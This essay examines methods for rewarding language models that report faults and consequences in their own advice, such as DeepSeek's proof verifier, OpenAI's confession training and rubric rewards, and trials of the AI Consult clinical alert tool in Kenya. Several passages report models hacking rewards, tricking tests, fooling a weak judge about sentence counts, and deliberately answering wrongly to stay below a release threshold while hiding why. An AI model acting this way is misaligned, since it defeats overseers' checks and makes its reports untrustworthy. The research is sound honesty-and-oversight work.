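The shopping tests are about lies and the safety tests are mostly about harmful requests, so neither study covers the case where a model answers a reasonable question honestly but recommends a faulty rule. The bonus scheme for the chain of shops shows how each method might handle that case.

With hindsight simulation, a simulated owner adopts the formula and sees the bill for bonuses a year later. If the bill includes $37,450,000 for the branch that opened in December, the rating will be terrible, and training will make such formulas less likely. But this works only if the simulation includes that branch. If it followed one branch chosen at random from 200, of which only one was new, 199 simulations in 200 would show a sensible bonus and earn a good rating.

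Even if the training worked, the owner might not learn what the problem was, because hindsight simulation rewards advice that turns out well, whether or not the model states any consequence. The model could start adding a cap to its bonus formulas because capped formulas had earned better ratings. That is better advice, but an owner who finds the cap arbitrary and deletes it gets the original problem back.

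Event-chain simulation produces a statement and searches beyond the typical case. For this formula, though, it would probably predict that managers work harder and some staff feel resentful, which is true of most bonus schemes. Running the formula on every branch is still the better way to find the $37 million.

A chain of events would be more useful for consequences that depend on how people respond to the rule. For example, the branch whose sales rose from $2,000,000 to $2,200,000 would get a bonus of $5,000. If its manager had known about the scheme and delayed $100,000 of December orders until January, sales would have risen from $1,900,000 to $2,300,000 and the bonus would have been $10,526, even though total sales over the two years were the same. Running the formula on past sales wouldn't reveal this, because nobody had a reason to delay orders before the scheme existed.

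Models can find this sort of loophole when training rewards them for it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) found that models trained on simulated social outcomes learned to exploit gaps between rules' wording and their purpose. A developer could use that ability to check the consequences of a proposed rule. One model would look for ways to abuse the rule, a program would calculate the gain from each, and an evaluator would rate the rule after seeing the results. To teach the model to warn the user, the evaluator would also have to reward it for describing the loophole.

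No one has tested this combination. The program could confirm the $10,526, but not that managers would delay their orders, which is a prediction about people. In a chain where head office controls the delivery dates, the warning would be a false alarm.

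## Rewarding a model for reporting its own faults

Hindsight simulation scores only how well the advice turned out, so a model may learn to cap its bonus formulas without ever telling the owner what the cap is for. Developers who also want the explanation can score it separately. DeepSeek and OpenAI both used this approach in late 2025, though not for recommendations. DeepSeek rewarded a model for pointing out faults in its own mathematical proofs, and OpenAI rewarded one for reporting instructions it had broken.

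### Grading the proof and grading the criticism

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Lean can't check such proofs, and many have no final number to compare with a known answer, so the researchers first trained a verifier.

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the proof's faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs in the same way, and the verifier's reward depended on how close it came to their scores:

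score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this scheme, a verifier can correctly give a bad proof 0, justify the score with a fault that doesn't exist, and still receive the full reward. Similarly, a critic that rejected the bonus formula over an imaginary arithmetic mistake would be right that the formula was bad but wouldn't help anyone fix it.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained another model on those grades to judge whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became a product:

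verifier's reward = format × score reward × quality of the analysis

Format is 1 if the verifier followed the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, a correct score supported only by invented faults can receive zero reward. With this reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write what that model rates highly.

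Models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 university-level proofs that experts had graded. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting rejected 73% of the flawed proofs, but only 55% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier of their own and added one improvement at a time. These are the results on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

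| Verifier | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 67.3% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded for its reasons too | 72.1% | 33.9% |
| With more expert-graded proofs | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| With repaired proofs added | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| With eight reviews that must all accept | 85.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 80.0% | 36.8% |

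Rewarding the verifier's reasons helped it catch more flawed proofs without adding false alarms, but the difference of about five percentage points amounts to fewer than five proofs. The choice of training examples mattered more. Most of the expert-graded proofs contained errors, so the verifier learned to reject too many proofs, as Arbiter did with programs in its trial run. The researchers then had models repair faulty proofs using the experts' corrections and added the repaired versions as sound examples, which cut false alarms by more than half. A developer training a consequence check would probably need the same mixture, pairing each absurd rule with a version that works.

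### A reward for two things at once

DeepSeek next used its verifier to train the model that writes the proofs. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws, which is the blind spot for one's own errors again. Shao and colleagues therefore made the self-assessment part of the task and scored it:

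reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score)

assessment score = (1 − |model's own score − verifier's score|) × quality of the assessment

The proof score is the verifier's 0, 0.5 or 1. The model's own score is the grade it gives its proof, on the same scale. The quality of the assessment comes from meta-verification, so invented faults lower it. Suppose that the quality is 1 when the assessment describes the proof correctly and 0 when it overlooks or invents a fault:

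| Proof | Model's assessment | Proof score | Assessment score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal error | "Complete" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatal error | Describes the error | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Small gap | "Complete" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Small gap | Describes the gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| No faults | Invents a fatal error | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| No faults | "Complete" | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

For any proof, an honest assessment adds 0.24 to the score. Closing the gap in the proof adds another 0.38, so repairing a fault scores better than admitting it. The model can't gain by planting an error and then confessing it, because a flawed proof with a fully honest report scores lower than a correct proof with a bad report.

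The formula works less well when the model is unsure. Suppose a model thinks its proof has a 70% chance of being complete and a 30% chance of containing a fatal error. Calling the proof complete earns an assessment score of 0.7 on average, calling it fatally flawed earns 0.3, and a cautious grade of 0.5 earns at most 0.5. The model therefore does best by calling the proof complete and leaving out its doubt. Someone asking about a medical treatment would want to hear about a 30% chance of serious harm, so a reward for consequence checks would have to score the probabilities the model states rather than a single grade.

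As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find and grading by hand took longer, so the researchers automated the grading too. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof, then used repeated runs of the second check to vote on every analysis that reported a fault. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed the vote, the proof got that score. If no reported fault passed, the proof got 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced all human grading in the last two rounds of training. It works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one. The fault in the bonus formula is likewise easier to confirm than to find, once somebody has named the December branch.

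### Sixty-four proofs at a time

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six, plus part of a fifth, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Both were gold-medal scores. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs.

The scores took a lot of computing. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It kept the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the reviews, and wrote a revision for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 reviews.

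Shao and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, in which the model revised a single proof up to seven times and stopped early if it gave the proof full marks. The average score rose substantially as they allowed more revisions. When the model chose the proof it had graded highest from 32 separate runs, the chosen proofs scored well above the average. However, they used their own verifier to score these proofs. They also give no single-attempt scores for the three competitions, so it is unclear how many of the 118 Putnam points came from repeated self-review.

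The effect of the 0.24 is also unknown, because the main text has no comparison with a model rewarded only for its proofs. Related experiments suggest that the 0.24 could matter. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that models can become worse at checking reasoning step by step when training rewards only their answers. *PAPO* (2026) rewarded the quality of a model's reasoning as well as its answer. On olympiad problems that both models solved, the model trained this way checked its answer in 47.7% of cases, compared with 22.7% for a model rewarded only for answers. For example, after finding x = 9, it put 9 back into the original equation. The extra checks had no errors to catch, since these answers were all correct.

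On problems that DeepSeek's model couldn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs, though the three competitions contained only four such problems. An adviser who can't find a good rule should likewise identify the faults in the rules it proposes.

### A report that can't hurt the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI rewarded a model's report on its answer separately from the answer itself. After GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025, has answered, a system message asks it for a "confession". The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, and analyses whether it followed each. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.

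A second model scores the confession for honesty. This score affects only the training of the confession, so admitting a broken rule can't lower the reward for the answer. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI applied confession training 25% of the time, using separate examples from the ordinary training.

DeepSeek's reward covers the whole response, so the model can raise its score by fixing a fault before it finishes. A confession comes after the response is finished, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. For the bonus scheme, DeepSeek's method would encourage the model to write a better formula, whereas OpenAI's would only encourage it to report honestly on the one it wrote.

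A model could also try to deceive the judge that scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so training on the task will favour the trick. If the model denies the trick in its confession, it might also fool the judge half the time. But it can instead show exactly how it tricked the tests, and if the judge accepts such evidence more than half the time, confessing scores better.

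An experiment with a weak judge supports this argument. The model had to write letters whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, including one with 11 words. As training went on, the judge missed more of the wrong counts in the letters. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

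OpenAI then tested the model on tasks designed to provoke made-up facts, broken instructions, scheming and cheating. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those with no misbehaviour, so it doesn't mean that the model reported 95.6% of its misbehaviour. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, gives a breakdown for the five tests on made-up facts:

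| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Made nothing up | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The article doesn't account for the other 4.7%.) By these figures, the model confessed in 93% of the responses where it had made something up and falsely confessed in 21% of those where it hadn't. About 78% of its confessions were correct, but that would fall to about 20% if only 5% of responses contained something made up. VentureBeat suggests that a company could automatically send an answer to a person when the confession reports a violation. In these tests, half of all answers would have been sent to a person.

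In 11 of the 12 tests, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. It isn't clear that training made a dishonest model honest. In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that the model had mainly shifted from saying it was unsure about a fault to saying plainly that it had failed an objective. More thorough reports would produce the same pattern. On one test, the model had been told it would not be released if it scored above 50%. After training, it admitted to submitting wrong answers on that test, but left out more often than before that it had done so to stay below the limit.

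### Faults that the model hasn't noticed

Nearly all the missing confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Few confessions were missed this way in OpenAI's tests, but such confusion could be most of the problem with absurd consequences. A model that recommends the bonus formula has followed the owner's request and tricked nobody. If it never thought of a branch with $400 of sales, it would honestly report that everything is in order.

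The judge can't easily correct this. It can quickly confirm a fault the model admits, but to confirm that a rule has no serious faults, it would have to go through the rule itself, which is the work the user wanted from the model. Barak and colleagues also point out that a confession's fixed form may keep the model from raising problems that developers didn't think to ask about.

A different form might catch more if it asked which cases get the highest and lowest results under the rule, and what those results are. A model that must give a counterexample every time will sometimes have to invent one, but every bonus formula has a highest payment to report. A program could check the answer, and the owner would see the $37 million even if the model didn't flag it as a problem. OpenAI's form already asks for unstated objectives, and a model that wrote down "the company can afford the bonuses"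 might then test whether that holds.

### Challenging one's own reasoning

Parab (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, trains a model to challenge its solution before anyone asks for a report. The model first solves a mathematics problem. One, two or three critics, all copies of the same model, then choose a step, ask "What if this step is wrong?" and work out another solution. Each solution gets a reward:

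reward = correct + 0.7 × repair − 0.2 × drift

The "correct" term is 1 if the final answer is right. The "repair" term is 1 if a critic gets the right answer after the first solution was wrong. The "drift" term penalises a critic that changes the problem or contradicts itself. Training then makes solutions more likely if they score above the average for that problem.

If the first solution is wrong and one of two critics repairs it, the rewards for the solution and the two critics are 0, 1.7 and 0, and training strongly favours the repair. If the first solution is right and one critic changes it to a wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and training discourages that challenge. A critic that raises a groundless doubt but still ends with the right answer gets 1, so the formula penalises false alarms only when they lead to a wrong answer.

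Parab reports that one or two critics worked better than more. In the main results for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, accuracy on school word problems rose by 2.25 points with one critic, 2.7 with two and 0.88 with three. At least one critic found the first wrong step in 58%, 74% and 69% of cases, respectively. Parab argues that a third critic mostly adds contradictory challenges, since disagreement between critics rose from 41% to 68%. But adding a critic can't by itself lower the odds that at least one finds the error, so the fall from 74% to 69% must come from chance or from differences in how the models trained.

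This is weak evidence about how many critics to use, because the comparison covers one small model and at most three critics. The paper's abstract claims gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but its tables show gains of 0.2 to 2.7. The paper also describes the baseline in one place as having the same training without critics, and in another as having no reinforcement learning. If the second description is right, reinforcement learning could explain the gains without the critics.

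The kind of question may be more useful than the result. For the bonus formula, a critic could ask "What if last year's sales were close to zero?" instead of doubting a step. But Parab's method needs the correct answer to every training problem, and a request for a bonus scheme doesn't have one.

### Advice without an answer key

For open-ended requests, developers increasingly use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging the answer to a particular request. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the basic formula:

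reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each s is the answer's score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. If a rubric for the bonus request included "explains what happens to new branches", training would reward a model for explaining it. But someone would have to think of the new branches before writing that criterion.

Experts can write good rubrics for subjects such as medicine, but *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this prohibitively expensive and has the model being trained do the research and write the rubrics. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes criteria for its own answer and earns a reward for meeting them. It could cheat by setting a few trivial criteria, so the researchers also score the answer against a separate reference rubric. A model that wrote its own consequence checks could cheat in the same way, by testing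 its formula only on branches with ordinary sales.

Rubrics don't guarantee large gains. In *Autorubric* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. Its average score on 81 other prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Even that score came from the best of ten versions, selected on the same 81 prompts. The model's scores on the training prompts had begun to fall by the end of training.

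Training on proofs or programs may not make up for this. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that models trained with a correctness check scored 30 to 35 on a test of open-ended answers, even when the training questions came from many subjects. A model trained on chat requests, with a reward model scoring the answers, scored 61. These scores measure the general quality of answers, not whether a model reports faults in its own answers.

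Honesty may carry over better. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden objectives. The paper proposes training honest reporting into an add-on that is inactive while the model writes its answer, so that this training can't make the answers worse.

None of these studies rewards a model for reporting the consequences of its advice. DeepSeek's reward would need few changes to work for a bonus formula. A program could run the formula on every branch, and the owner could say which payments are unacceptable. The model would earn 0.24 for naming the December branch and 1.00 for repairing the formula and assessing it correctly.

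A fine for late pickup at a daycare centre is harder to grade, because the grader has to predict how parents will respond. Suppose a model recommends a fine and correctly warns that parents may come later as a result, as they did in Haifa, but the grader believes that fines always reduce lateness. The grader gives the recommendation full marks but treats the warning as an invented fault, so the model scores 0.76 in total instead of the 1.00 it would have scored without the warning. The check that protects users from false alarms about proofs would then train the model to leave out a true and surprising warning. Adding more graders wouldn't help if they all shared the same mistaken belief. A more lenient grader could instead reward imaginary consequences, much as Opus accepted too many counterexamples to definitions.

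Confessions mostly avoid this problem because they concern the model's own conduct, which leaves evidence a judge can check. The judge can count the words in a letter or read the code that tricked a test, though a weak judge may need someone to point out where to look. Next month's pick-up times at the daycare centre aren't in the conversation, so a judge can't use it to check a prediction about them.

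Developers could reduce the problem by including cases with known results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) does something similar when training models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an action. Nine tenths of its reward weight goes to a model judge's scores and one tenth to automatic checks, which are available for only some examples. The researchers found that these checks made it harder for the model to exploit the judge. For advice, automatic checks could use formulas that a program can run and policies whose effects economists have measured. Nobody has tested whether a model trained this way would also give honest warnings about new policies. But if the grader had the Haifa results, the warning about late fines would raise the model's reward instead of lowering it.

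## Whether AI warnings improved decisions in Kenyan clinics

A developer can reward a model for correct warnings, but the warnings are useful only if people act on them and make better decisions as a result. Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this with patients. Its software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what clinicians write during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes.

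*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomised trial of AI Consult that found no significant benefit to patients' health. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Treatment counted as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

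Clinicians examined the patients and chose the treatments, and AI Consult checked their decisions. The trial therefore shows what happens when people receive a model's warnings, but not whether a model can find faults in its own advice.

### What the trial could detect

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool. Clinical officers train for three years and often treat patients without a doctor. Six family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, decided which events counted as failures.

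Raw failure rates were slightly lower for clinicians without the AI tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread over the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The margin of error ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

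The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%. A benefit that large now looks unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would mean 2,000 fewer a year if it held for all of Penda's 400,000 annual visits.

Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. A child with an undetected defect may seem well for much longer than 14 days, so a count of early treatment failures could easily miss the benefit of that warning.

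In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the medical notes contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. An earlier study of AI Consult also found better notes but no clear improvement in patients' health.

### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

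- Green means no concerns, and a tick appears.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the message or ignore it.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

The clinician can leave the decision unchanged even after a red alert. Penda had considered running the check later, when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

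### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. These add up to 39,579 visits, although the paper's abstract gives 39,849.

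A panel of 108 outside doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They didn't know which clinicians had the tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. These are the relative reductions in the error rate for clinicians with AI Consult:

| Part of the visit | First month | Main period (seven weeks) |
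|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, the outside doctors found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with about 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with about 57%.

Part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors who rated the visits saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones (600 characters against 490 by the end). The largest reduction was in errors of history and examination, where clinicians can improve the score by recording a question they would have asked anyway. The doctors' agreement on whether a visit contained an error was also low, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

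When GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%, compared with the doctors' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already influenced the notes. A developer who used only a model judge could therefore overestimate how much a tool like this helps. (OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors.)

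Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance.

Patients' reactions can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted, much as the shoppers in the simulated store were happy with a false promise.

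### Introducing a tool and getting people to use it

In the first month, clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to act on it. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference. Penda's managers reviewed these alerts and found most of them valid.

Penda then asked respected colleagues to coach the others. It also told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group.

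The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% to 13%. The coaching probably contributed, but during the first month Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions to prevent needless alerts. The margins of error for the two periods overlap, so the improvement is less certain than it appears.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the comparison group. The clinicians with the tool may have been learning to avoid mistakes, or learning to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

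The later trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so its results are a better guide to what an ordinary clinic could expect. The lack of incentives may also have reduced the benefit.

### The same plans, judged by doctors who saw the patient

A study in Kano, Nigeria, separated the quality of notes from the quality of care more directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers examine 660 patients and draft a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers used 491 of these blind comparisons because a software error had affected the earlier ones.

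The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful. Academic doctors who read only the notes also rated the revised plans higher. But the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement, and the revised plans were no closer to the physicians' own.

After receiving the model's feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

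Neither the model nor a doctor who reads only the notes can tell when the health worker forgot to ask about a symptom. This may explain why the academic doctors were more impressed than the physicians on site. It is also a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan error rates, which came from doctors who never met the patients.

### How an accurate critic can make results worse

A warning can also turn a good decision into a bad one. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps. A small critic monitored each agent and interrupted when it predicted the agent would fail. In one version, the software undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In another, the agent received a warning and continued.

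The critic was good at predicting failure. Given a case from a failing run and one from a successful run, it would rate the failing one as riskier about 94% of the time. But on a set of questions that required combining several facts, the MiniMax-M2.1 agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38% when the critic could undo the agent's actions.

The effect of a critic depends on three rates:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

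Here p is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, r is the share of those runs that the critic rescues, and d is the share of good runs that it spoils. MiniMax's result would follow, for example, if the critic rescued 4 of 36 failing runs and spoiled 30 of 64 good ones:

| Without the critic | Succeeds with the critic | Fails with the critic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 34 | 30 | 64 |
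| Would fail | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

In this example, r is 11% and d is 47%, so the change is 0.36 × 0.11 − 0.64 × 0.47, or −26 percentage points. The critic's interruptions help only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d ÷ (r + d), which is 81% here.

Most of the damage came from how the agents reacted. In nearly all the spoiled runs on these questions, the critic interrupted at the first or second step, when the agent was already on course to succeed. The agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. For another agent, Qwen3-8B, the critic was almost as harmful as random interruptions. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 57% of runs without interruptions, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate.

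Even a perfect critic that interrupted only failing runs would have raised the success rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. Explaining the problem didn't reliably help. When MiniMax received a specific explanation instead of a standard warning, its success rate fell from 37% to 25%.

The critic did help on simulated household tasks. The agent, Qwen3-8B, failed 89% of the time in a pilot, above the break-even point of 82%. In the full test, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The critics were small and the agents fairly weak, so these rates may not apply to a late-2026 model, but the formula applies to any check.

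Developers can instead let the agent finish two attempts and choose the better one. Always choosing correctly would have added 7 to 11 points on the questions. Developers can also abandon a poor run and start again. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a system that does this and uses 15–20% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while wrongly flagging 5% of good runs. A false alarm then leads to an extra attempt but doesn't confuse the agent halfway through.

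A critic's accuracy can also be misleading if the critic mostly detects hard tasks, because it may correctly predict failure on a task that no retry would solve. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

### When the adviser reviews its own advice

None of these clinical studies had a model review its own medical advice before giving it, so they can't show how often such a review would correct a dangerous recommendation or make a safe one dangerous.

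Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's review of its own olympiad answers shows why the second risk matters. It corrected 9 of 48 wrong answers but made 3 of 52 right ones wrong. At the same rates, an adviser that was right 90 times in 100 would correct about 2 of its 10 wrong answers and make about 5 of its 90 right ones wrong, leaving about 87 right. By the formula above, self-review at these rates helps only when more than about 24% of the answers are wrong.

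Three cases in which a right answer became wrong are too few to give a reliable rate, and a better adviser would probably produce fewer. Still, the example shows that self-review can improve accuracy on difficult test questions but reduce it when the original advice is usually sound. A trial of self-review in medicine, law or finance would therefore need to report how many right answers became wrong, as well as overall accuracy.

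In the Kenyan clinics, a person decided whether to act on each warning. If a model revises its advice before showing it, the user can't make that judgment and may never learn that the first answer was better. Showing the original recommendation with the warning would avoid this, but only if people can tell which warnings deserve attention.

### Which warnings people act on

Penda found that clinicians could start to ignore alerts if too many were red. In early tests, the model gave red alerts for missing details in a patient's history. The details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. Even after such changes, some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, in which frequent warnings wear people out and they stop paying attention.

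In the later trial, clinicians' responses to the red alerts were a bigger problem than false alarms. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the alerts and judged 92% to be mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified 72% of the time.

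People also have to choose the right warnings to follow. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice from AI Consult (*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). AI Consult gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 67 of them (58%) some or all of that advice appeared in the final notes. Clinicians used its advice to reduce an existing risk in 118 visits, which the researchers give as 22% of the cases where it offered beneficial advice. The researchers conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

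That comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. In many of the most serious cases, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician who changed nothing counted as following harmful advice, while following helpful advice required a change. Since clinicians made no changes in 62% of all visits, some of the gap may reflect a tendency to leave the notes as they were. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

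The Nigerian study is better evidence that people struggle to filter advice. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. Recommendations about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, so following more of them wouldn't have helped.

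A list of minor problems could plausibly hide a serious one, but these studies don't test this directly. The Nigerian health workers might have been just as bad at judging a single recommendation. To test the idea, researchers could show a serious warning to some people by itself and to others among several minor ones, then compare how many in each group act on it.

Graded alerts are meant to prevent this problem, but they work only if the grades are accurate. Korom and colleagues compared the final colour for each part of a visit with the doctors' ratings:

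| Final colour | Treatment errors | Diagnostic errors | Errors in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 68% | 46% | 29% |
| Yellow | 54% | 35% | 33% |
| Green | 34% | 21% | 31% |

The colours separated riskier decisions from safer ones for treatment and diagnosis, but not for tests. Even in visits that ended with a green tick, the doctors found a treatment error a third of the time.

Some of the alerts concerned patients who died. In the first month of the 2025 study, AI Consult gave several red alerts about an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The infant died, and reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which didn't always appear on screen at that stage. A young adult with chest pain died in the comparison group, where the software had recorded red alerts but was set not to show them. Reviewers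 thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

A consequence check for the bonus formula could work similarly. The $37,450,000 payment would produce a red alert that the owner had to acknowledge, while the chance that an older branch might be annoyed would produce a yellow bell. The developer could then record how often people kept a formula unchanged after a red alert, as Penda did with its clinicians. If this happened often, the developer would need to find out whether the alerts were wrong, hard to see or simply ignored.
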